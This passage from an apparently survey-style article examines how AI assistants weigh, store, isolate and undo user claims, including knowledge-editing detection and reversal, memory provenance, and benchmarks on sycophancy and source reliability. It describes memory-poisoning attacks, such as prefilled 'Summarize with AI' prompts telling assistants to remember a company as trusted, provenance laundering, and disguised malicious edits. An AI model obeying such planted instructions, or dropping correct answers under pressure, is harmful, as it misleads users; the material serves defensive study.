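| Nous, trusting the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous, with the lower of the two scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fifty reports do no better than one because the formula counts a report scored below 0.5 as evidence against its own claim. With two possible values, each report with r = 0.2 multiplies the odds of its claim by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Singh found that the protection holds for channels scored up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. At 0.55, fifty reports multiply the odds of their claim by roughly 22,800, while four opposing reports at 0.9 multiply the odds of the competing claim by only 6,561. Nous counts every repetition as new evidence, so it also needs a way to discount copies from any channel scored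 even slightly above 0.5.

The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible values. With |V| possible values, the same formula implies that a report counts in favour of its claim whenever r is above 1/|V|. With five possible directors, fifty reports from a channel scored 0.3 could therefore change the answer.

This protection harms honest users of a low-trust channel. If a visitor correctly names Lindqvist through such a channel, the system becomes more confident in Okafor, whereas under Bayes' rule a completely uninformative source would have no effect. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel scored 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

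These were small, synthetic tests, and Singh assigned the provenance scores by hand. The 0% attack success rate also depends on attackers using only their own channel. When a trusted tool repeated the same lie, the attack succeeded every time, because the claim inherited the tool's high score. The rate returned to 0% in the simulation when the claim kept its original source's score. Singh didn't build a general way to track claims through trusted tools, and describes this as harder than the belief update itself.

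### Recording the route a claim took

Any sender can write "from the museum's board" on a message. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a system learns about a claim's source only from text, whoever controls the text can claim the extra trust given to a reliable source.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, proposes that the software record whether each claim came from the model's weights, a document store, an inference or a user's statement, rather than have a classifier guess. In this proposal, the system accepts a user's correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or if the document store supports the correction.

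In a test with a very small language model and 60 geographical facts, the system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections to beliefs it held (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%). It accepted true corrections at about three times the rate of false ones, but most of those it accepted were still false because there were so many more false ones. It also accepted every correction on subjects where it held no belief, including 62 false ones, so it would have accepted the story about prison. Much of the benefit came from the document store, which had entries for just over half of the subjects. Provenance labels reduced confident false answers from 3.1% to 1.8%, short of Cochinescu's target of a two-point reduction.

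A claim's route can also disappear when a language model summarises its memories. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow, which a summary then records as the user's own habit. Their remedy limits the authority of each claim q in a summary:

auth(q) ≤ min auth(oᵢ), over all the observations oᵢ that support q.

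The platform assigns these levels of authority, and the model that writes the summary can't change them. In one set of synthetic tests, 93% of attacks succeeded when there was no defence. This defence let no unauthorised high-risk action through, provided the platform's own records were correct.

Xu and colleagues use the rule to decide whether an agent may act, for example by making a purchase. It is less suitable for deciding what is true. If a board notice and a forum post both name Lindqvist, the claim gets only the forum's authority, whereas under Bayes' rule a weak supporting report would never cancel a strong one. A system that edits facts could keep the full list of sources and weigh each separately.

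*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps such a record. The prototype signs each memory cryptographically and stores a graph of which earlier memories influenced that memory. In a scripted test, it was the only one of three defences that stopped all three kinds of attack. A signature identifies only the account, though, and someone may have stolen the account's password. If the museum discovers that a staff account has been sending lies, the graph would at least help it find the account's other claims and the memories that depend on them.

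## The view that user claims should be kept apart and reversible

A system may not need to settle whether a claim is true if accepting it affects only the person who made it and the system can undo it later. Suppose a visitor tells an assistant that Lindqvist directs the Harbour Museum. The assistant could answer "Lindqvist" to that visitor from then on and keep answering "Okafor" to everyone else. This approach works for someone who has never sent a claim before, unlike a rule based on track records.

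When users make claims about anything other than themselves, the argument depends mostly on incentives. A prankster who wants thousands of people to hear that Okafor has gone achieves nothing by convincing an assistant that answers only that prankster.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, n the number of people whose answers it changes, b the benefit of each answer it corrects and h the harm of each answer it makes wrong. The expected value of accepting the claim is

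n[pb − (1 − p)h].

Limiting the claim to one user reduces n to 1, which shrinks the benefit as much as the harm. Separation can therefore change a negative expected value to a positive one only if it also raises p. Suppose that b and h are both 1. If a shared model has 10,000 users and 40% of the claims sent to it are true, accepting one has an expected value of −2,000. If 90% of the claims that people tell their own assistants are true, accepting one has an expected value of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but p is probably higher for private claims because people have less reason to lie to their own assistants.

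A private claim can still harm the user who made it. A visitor who has confused the Harbour Museum with the Harbour Gallery will hear the mistake repeated and may take the repetition as confirmation. An answer such as "You told me in May that Lindqvist is the director" makes this less likely. Private claims can also harm other people. If an employer's assistant remembers the false story about Lindqvist's prison sentence, the employer may turn Lindqvist down for a job.

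### Stores that test which questions an edit affects

The simplest way to keep claims apart is to label each entry in an external memory with the user's account and search only that account's entries. The system must also work out which questions each entry applies to. Researchers call this the entry's scope.

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced, makes this test explicit. It stores edits as text and leaves the original model f unchanged. When a question x arrives, a small classifier g estimates the probability that x falls within the scope of each stored edit. If z is the edit with the highest probability, the answer is

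h(z, x) if g(z, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise,

where h is a second, smaller model that answers as if the edit were true. In one example, the edit names Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister. Its scope includes "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the post. SERAC uses only one edit at a time, which stops edits from interfering with one another but makes it hard to answer a question that depends on two of them.

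An edit in SERAC can also change an attitude. Mitchell and colleagues gave a small chatbot an edit consisting only of the topic "vaccines" and the sentiment "positive", and its distrustful replies became mostly favourable. SERAC would process an edit with the opposite sentiment in the same way, since its classifier tests only whether an edit is relevant.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRACE, a method that checks inside the model whether an edit applies to a question. For each edit, GRACE stores the model's internal state for the question as a key, along with a replacement state that leads to the requested answer. Each key has a radius. If the state for a new question falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the replacement state. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. When two nearby keys need different answers, as might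 happen with the museum and the gallery, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. This keeps the edits apart, but a reworded question may then fall outside both radii.

After 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, GRACE scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on the model's original test, where the unedited model had scored 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many edits had the same answer and could share a key. Deleting a shared key would undo several edits at once.

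WISE, a method from 2024, copies part of one layer, writes edits into the copy and uses the model's internal activity to choose between the copy and the original for each question. MELO stores edits in adapters, which are small, removable sets of added weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Has this Fact been Edited?* that an operator can undo edits made with SERAC, GRACE or MELO by removing the added module. Removing the whole module also undoes the good edits, so an operator can reverse a single claim only if it has its own entry or adapter.

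### Undoing one claim among many

Deleting an entry doesn't always restore what came before it. If a memory replaced "Okafor" with "Lindqvist", deleting "Lindqvist" leaves neither name in the memory. The model may still recall "Okafor" from its training, but it can't recover a user's previous address that way. OneEdit handles this for weight edits by saving the changes, and an external memory can do the same by logging every request and the entry it replaced.

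The most reliable way to remove an old request is to start from the original state and replay the log without it. Suppose a request on Monday changes an entry from Okafor to Lindqvist, and another on Tuesday changes it from Lindqvist to Moreau. If Monday's report turns out to be false, replaying the log without it still gives Moreau, but restoring the value that Monday's request replaced would wrongly bring back Okafor. The log must also cover anything the system derived from a request, because a summary stating that "Moreau succeeded Lindqvist" would otherwise preserve the false report.

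### How current assistants store what users tell them

The main commercial assistants keep a separate memory for each user. The table below compares three of them, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Assistant | What it keeps | If the user deletes the chat | Undoing and records |
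|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that it keeps updating, or a list of saved memories | A separate saved memory may remain | Some plans include version history |
| Claude | Individual topics, with a separate memory for each project | Related memories remain | Users can edit or delete a topic, but a full reset is permanent |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories and details inferred from chats, in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox | Saved memories remain, while inferred details disappear within seven days once no chat contains them | Users can delete memories, but memory actions leave no audit log entries |

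Gemini works in a similar way. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users can enter facts in its settings or ask it to remember something during a chat.

All of these systems let users remove what they have said, but removal can take several steps. To erase a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and any other source that contains it, such as a file or connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes the assistant less likely to bring the fact up. ChatGPT may list the memories and chats that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. A user who discovers a false memory therefore can't always tell which earlier answers it affected.

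Some assistants also restrict what they remember. Claude doesn't save criminal history, even when a user asks it to. If this rule covers other people as well as the user, Claude would not save the story about Lindqvist's prison sentence, whether or not the story was true.

Claims can leave a user's memory in at least two ways. Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing memories from other companies' assistants, so a false memory could move from one product to another. More importantly, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts. Google also lets Gemini users choose whether it uses their data to improve its AI. A company can filter this material before training, so a false claim about the museum won't necessarily reach the next model. If it does,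 it affects everyone who uses the model, and deleting the user's memory no longer removes it.

### When someone else writes to a user's memory

Keeping users' claims apart protects users from one another only if each user chooses what goes into their own assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of people's assistants. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

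The links often sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites. Some prompts included complete marketing copy for the assistant to store.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many memories changed. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The report is good evidence that ordinary companies see a commercial advantage in changing assistants' memories, which weakens the argument that people have little reason to lie to a private memory.

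Separation limited each successful attempt to one user, but a company can show the same link to everyone who visits its website. If 100,000 people click and the instruction works on 2% of them, 2,000 users' memories will contain it. Nobody can fix the problem by deleting a single entry, as they could in a shared store. The pattern is also harder to notice because each user sees only their own answers.

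An instruction to trust a source can also do more damage than a single false fact, because it affects how the assistant treats later claims. If an assistant trusts a museum blog, it may also believe a commenter there who names Lindqvist as director. Microsoft raises the same concern about sites that include comments and forums.

Research on memory poisoning also supports this view. Outside text can enter an agent's memory, persist into later sessions and influence what the agent does, as in the attacks that Xu and colleagues simulated. Recording where each claim came from would help, because the system could then treat an instruction from a web page differently from something the user said.

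Microsoft advises people to review their assistants' memories and delete anything they don't recognise, but it acknowledges that many users wouldn't suspect a problem or know how to check. An employer's administrators can search for and delete memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but they can't restrict what kind of information enters a memory.

### What other users lose

A private memory corrects facts about the world mainly for users who already know them, because one user's correct report never helps the others. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the Harbour Museum in the month after Lindqvist takes over, and three of them already know about the appointment and tell their assistants. Those three get the right name, and the other 9,997 get "Okafor" until the operator updates the shared model.

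An operator could keep new claims private at first and treat several similar reports as a reason to check the museum's website. If the website confirmed the appointment, the operator would update the shared model. Otherwise, the claims would stay private. This would recover much of the lost benefit, but somebody would still have to decide whether the claim is true. The operator would also have to compare what different users have told their assistants, which many users would consider private.

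### Detecting edits in a model's weights

Once a false claim has changed a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete. An operator may have edited a shared model by mistake, or someone may have downloaded a model that a stranger edited. In either case, the first task is to find out which of the model's answers come from edits.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* trained a classifier to do this for two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT, and also MEND and MALMEN, which both train a second network to calculate the changes to the weights. They asked the models about edited and unedited facts in new wording, and recorded the last hidden state (the model's internal numbers just before it answers) and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. The classifier learned from 126 examples, half of them edited. The table gives its F1 scores, where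 100 is perfect. It scored between 46 and 50 on a model with no edits.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

ROME's edits are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. Output probabilities alone were sometimes enough to detect edits. For MEND on CounterFact, they scored 76.5, compared with 73.0 for both kinds of evidence together. An auditor might therefore be able to detect edits without access to the weights if the provider shares the model's output probabilities.

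The classifier is designed for an auditor who knows the editing method and has a list of facts to check. It also needs examples of edited facts, though these can come from a related model. A classifier trained on edits to GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits in a version of the model further trained to follow instructions. A change of editing method is a bigger problem, since *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors don't generalise well to methods they weren't trained on.

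False alarms would also be common in practice. About half the facts in the tests were edited, and the scores for ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the unedited ones. If only 100 of 10,000 facts were edited, it would catch about 90 of them and raise roughly 860 false alarms. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone changed the answer, since an edit naming Lindqvist would trigger it whether or not the edit was true.

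### Tracing and reversing edits

A list of suspicious facts is often unavailable, so Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to identify the edit from the weights alone. Their method, EditScope, uses 600 practice edits whose new objects are known. It places each edited weight matrix in the model, feeds in the same five meaningless tokens, and trains other weights until the model outputs the new object. Given an unfamiliar matrix, the model should then output a name such as "Lindqvist".

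To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix W′ into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest, and discarded the k largest:

W′ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, for i = 1 to r, and W̃ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, for i = k + 1 to r.

Each σᵢ is the size of a part, uᵢ and vᵢ are its directions, and r is the number of parts. ROME has to make the new object very prominent, so its change tends to be in the largest parts. Removing these parts requires no training and no knowledge of the edited fact. The table shows the results for single ROME edits on CounterFact.

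| Model | New object correctly traced | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Tracing also worked on kinds of fact absent from the practice edits, with accuracy between 87% and nearly 100%. But the name "Lindqvist" doesn't reveal what the edit claims about Lindqvist. A separate classifier choosing among 30 relations was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3. The practice edits started from the unedited model. An auditor without that model would have to make the practice edits on top of the suspicious one, which may work less well.

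Reversal removes false answers more reliably than it restores the old ones. After reversal, GPT-J gave neither the edited answer nor the original for about 18% of the facts. In one example, Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", but after reversal it continued with "for the New York Jets". The reversal figures also use the best k for each model, which the researchers found by comparing the reversed model's answers with the original ones, so an auditor without the original answers would have to guess k. Reversing edits in Llama 3 didn't reduce its scores on six general language tests.

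Tracing worked about as well on MEND edits, and on MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, as on ROME edits, but its accuracy fell to 66% on MEMIT edits to Mistral 7B. Reversal was generally less successful than with ROME. The best rates for MEMIT were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to protect existing knowledge, doesn't concentrate its edits in the largest parts. Youssef and colleagues had to remove 2,162 parts to restore 64% of Llama 3's answers, and tracing succeeded less than 3% of the time. A malicious editor could choose such a method to make edits harder to trace and reverse.

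Removing the largest parts also undoes every prominent edit, including the correct ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, instead use a list of the facts to reverse to learn which numbers within those parts to shrink. In one test, they made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and selected 50 for reversal. The model returned to its original answer on 96% of the selected facts and kept its edited answer on 74% of the others. For Llama 3 with MEMIT, the figures were 59% and 55%. Editing the selected facts back with AlphaEdit preserved more of the other edits in both cases, but usually preserved fewer on the zsRE dataset.

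An edit may leave much of the old knowledge in place. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence of 16 input vectors to place before each question, without changing the edited weights. Across three models and five editing methods, this restored the original model's top answer for 80% of facts that weren't used in training. A version made of ordinary text, which a user could type, recovered 49%. However, training the vectors required the unedited model, and training either version required the original answers to a set of edited facts.

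| Method | Access to the edited model | What the auditor must know | Is the original model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edits | Hidden states or output probabilities | The editing method and the facts to check | Not if some edits are already known; otherwise for practice edits |
| Tracing edits | Weights | The editing method | The tests used it for practice edits |
| Reversing all edits | Weights | Which matrices changed, and a suitable k | No, except to choose the best k |
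| Reversing selected edits | Weights | Which matrices changed, and which facts to reverse | No |
| Recovering answers with input vectors | Inputs, and gradients during training | Original answers for a set of edited facts | Yes, during training |

An operator who has kept the original weights needs none of this, because reloading them and replaying the log without the bad request gives an exact result. A copy of a model with eight billion weights takes up only about 16 gigabytes. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that weight changes can reveal which facts someone edited, so a record of them could also let an auditor check whether an update contains only the corrections its publisher announced. The paper also describes a way to disguise edits, which would make this check less dependable.

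An auditor without the original weights can often remove a ROME edit, but has no original answer to compare the result with. If the model goes back to "Okafor", only outside evidence can show whether that name is right. These experiments also cover only methods designed to edit particular facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves fine-tuning edits to future work, so its results don't show whether an auditor could find a claim about Lindqvist that a shared model had learned from users' chats.

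## Can models tell a true update from a false claim?

Two of the five views depend heavily on whether models can tell a true update from a false claim. A model that resists contradictions must still accept a true report that Lindqvist has replaced Okafor at the Harbour Museum, and without an outside check, it has only its own judgement to separate that report from false ones. A model that weighs sources must know that the museum's board is more reliable than an anonymous post, and act on that. The other three views rely less on the model's judgement. The detector of dissonant statements doesn't help here, because its developers never tested it on true reports of a change.

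### Learn2Discern

A benchmark called Learn2Discern tests both abilities. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, describe a three-step procedure:

1. The model answers a question that has a numeric answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Call this answer P₁.
2. The researchers multiply the true answer T by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to produce a claim C.
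3. They tell the model that a particular news website said the answer is C, and ask what it thinks now. Call the new answer P₂.

The 4,248 questions came from trivia and common-sense tests, a long-running survey of American opinion, World Bank statistics and real web searches. The team chose 132 news websites whose reliability scores combine several existing sets of ratings. Both the popular and the obscure sites included reliable and unreliable ones, so the team could separate the effects of popularity and reliability.

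If Δ = |P₁ − P₂| is the size of the model's change, the main measures are:

- Source discernment, the rank correlation between Δ and the website's reliability. A model that changes its answer more for reliable sites scores above 0.
- Truth discernment, the rank correlation between Δ and I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, where I is how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. If a model thinks Africa has 50 countries and the truth is 54, a claim of 53 has an I of 3 and a claim of 40 has an I of −10.
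- Correct defence, the share of cases in which a model with the right answer keeps it after a website gives a wrong one.

The team ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, six of which are in the table. The others were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
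| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When two websites made the same claim about the same question, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. If a model either adopts a claim or ignores it, 52% means that it adopts claims from the more reliable site about 4 percentage points more often. Popularity had roughly twice the effect of reliability, but both correlations were small (0.07 and 0.03).

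Newer and larger models were generally better at truth discernment and correct defence, but not at source discernment. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4o on truth but lower on sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim fits its existing knowledge, whereas judging a website takes specific knowledge that training may not provide. Across all the models, when a model changed a wrong first answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials compared with 21.3%).

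Ignorance about the websites explains only part of this. When a prompt asked models to rate each site before answering, their ratings correlated moderately well with the real scores (0.41). But the size of their changes correlated with their own ratings at only 0.46, so they often failed to act on what they had just written. The researchers also tested whether models were sensibly discounting hearsay, since a user was only reporting what a website had said. Source discernment stayed close to zero when they told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the model itself had found the claim in a web search.

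Some prompts helped. Asking first for a reliability rating raised source discernment to 0.089, and asking the model to check whether its original answer was correct improved correct defence. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth measures. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also made models change their answers too much and abandon correct ones.

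The team asked 299 American chatbot users whether they wanted these three behaviours. More than 90% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for reliable sources and for claims closer to the truth, and 84% agreed that it should keep a correct answer. Most also said they would trust a chatbot less if it lacked these behaviours.

If a model's first answers were always right and it then adopted every claim in full, its truth score would be −1, not 0, because its answers would change most when the claims were furthest from the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's negative score may therefore come mostly from a readiness to adopt whatever claims it reads on a website, which would also explain why it gave up nearly half of its correct answers. A more basic limit is that the benchmark's facts, such as what Americans believed in 1973, can't change, so a model can have an excellent correct-defence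 score and still reject Lindqvist's appointment.

### How much weight the prior gets

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou studied a similar conflict in *ClashEval* (2024). They gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, with documents in which they had altered the answers. The models replaced their own correct answers with the documents' wrong ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer. These models are now outdated, but newer work has also found that whether a model accepts a claim depends on how probable the claim already was under the model.

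*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measures this dependence with a simple equation. Let q be the probabilities a model gives to different answers before it sees a claim, and p the probabilities afterwards. If the claim proposes answer v, then for any other answer y,

log[p(v)/p(y)] = w log[q(v)/q(y)] + t,

where t is the push from the claim and w is the weight on the model's prior knowledge. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. In tests with arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, so every model gave its own prior too little weight.

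Suppose a model considers Okafor 99 times as likely as Lindqvist to be the director. With w = 1, a claim has to multiply the odds by 99 to make the two names equally likely. With w = 0.4, it has to multiply them by only about 6. The prior still matters, so the model accepts a false claim with a high prior probability more easily than a true claim with a low one. Errors that a model was already likely to make did more damage than random ones. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. If the model was already likely to make that mistake, the report reinforces it.

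A larger problem for any system that relies on a model's judgement is that some models in the same experiments correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then used it anyway when solving the problem. In logic puzzles, they used 93% to 100% of the answers they had rejected. To make the model's verdict binding, an operator should therefore ask for it in a separate step and use ordinary software to block whatever the model rejects.

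### Newer models and stated reliability

The newest model in the Learn2Discern results, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and several generations have followed. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than they followed the user. When the prompt included the percentage of a source's earlier answers that had been correct, models followed the source more often as that percentage rose. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

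These results don't contradict Learn2Discern, because the tasks are different. Shapira and colleagues put the source's reliability in the prompt, whereas Learn2Discern gave only a website's name and left the model to recall whether the site was reliable. The newer models may also be better at recalling this, but this experiment didn't test that. These results suggest that operators should have software look up a sender's record and give it to the model. Leaving this to users would be risky, because when a user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most of the models moved nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly.

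Current models also defend correct work well when they can check it themselves. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated student insists that a correct solution to a problem about forces in structures is wrong. GPT-6 Astra upheld the correct work in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon in over 90%. Models can check these solutions by recalculating the forces, but they cannot use calculation to check who directs the Harbour Museum.

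### Repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

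*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn, gave higher truth ratings to statements it had already seen. In the paper's own tests in simulated social media, the effects of repetition varied between models.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six older models out of correct answers over up to four turns, using repetition, logic, appeals to authority and appeals to emotion. GPT-4o mini kept its correct answer in 84% of general-knowledge cases but only 43% of medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B did so in about 4% of general-knowledge cases and usually gave in at the first message. Larger models were not always more resistant, as the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 resisted better on average than the 72-billion one. Asking models to state their confidence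 made them give in sooner.

Challenging a model without evidence can also be useful, because its first answer may be wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers again. If it has room to reason, asking "are you sure?" can lead it to find its own mistake. A system that judges edit requests should therefore let the model reason before giving a verdict. A test that allows only a one-word reply may overstate how readily the model would accept false claims in use.

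### Training models to resist only bad arguments

Developers can train a model to resist persuasion, but it may then ignore good evidence too. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), a model's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when researchers asked whether it was sure. Training it only to resist nearly eliminated the fall, but overall accuracy was about 44%, compared with 73% without this training, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training on a mixture of good and bad persuasion gave the best accuracy after a challenge.

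Mixed training doesn't always work, though. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. Before extra training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. The team then trained it to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by 54 points.

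Training on both goals together reduced this trade-off, but still failed to improve both rates in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and data set. This seems to be partly because the two behaviours share many internal components. Similarly, when Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

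The same link appears in the newer commercial models. When half the claims were correct and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers that users suggested, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It also adopted only 27% of the answers from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also lowered both rates. A developer who reports only how often a model resists false claims could therefore make a model that resists most claims look like one that can tell which are true.

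Huang, Kwak and An fine-tuned models on examples of successful persuasion. GPT-4o mini then resisted persuasion 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. The high scores would be more informative alongside the share of true corrections that the trained models still accepted.

### True news that chatbots denied

The United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern Time that day, *WIRED* asked four free AI services why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that no credible reporting supported the premise. Marcus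 noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake. Their training couldn't have included the event either, so they must have had access to newer information.

*WIRED* attributed the errors to the models' training data cutoffs (September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the difference was whether the service had searched. Services don't search for every question because searching takes time and costs money. Perplexity attributed its own error to its system flagging the question as likely fraud, which can lead the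 system to use less computing power on an answer.

Asking one question twice gives little evidence of how often this happens, and far more reports were online by the second attempt. But there was another such error that week. On 6 January, Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the prize. ChatGPT stuck to a false answer, though newspapers had reported the award widely months before.

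### False stories that chatbots rejected

Chatbots did much better in tests from July 2026, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online, took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each, and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which had web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, meaning that they challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Ordinary search results failed to challenge false stories more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often still.

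One of NPR's leading questions had the same form as *WIRED*'s:

| | *WIRED*'s question | NPR's question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, in brief | Why did the US capture Maduro? | Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery? |
| Is the premise true? | Yes | No, Russia shelled it |
| Correct response | Accept the premise | Reject the premise |
| What chatbots did | ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected it | All of them rejected it |

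A chatbot that never searched and rejected every report of an event it hadn't heard of would answer both questions by denying the premise. It would do well on NPR's test, where every story was false, and badly on *WIRED*'s. The three-quarters figure is good news for people who encounter propaganda, but the test behind it would need some equally surprising true stories to measure how well chatbots tell true stories from false ones.

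### What search adds

Let s be the share of questions for which a chatbot searches, A its accuracy when it searches, and B its accuracy when it relies on training alone. Its overall accuracy is

sA + (1 − s)B.

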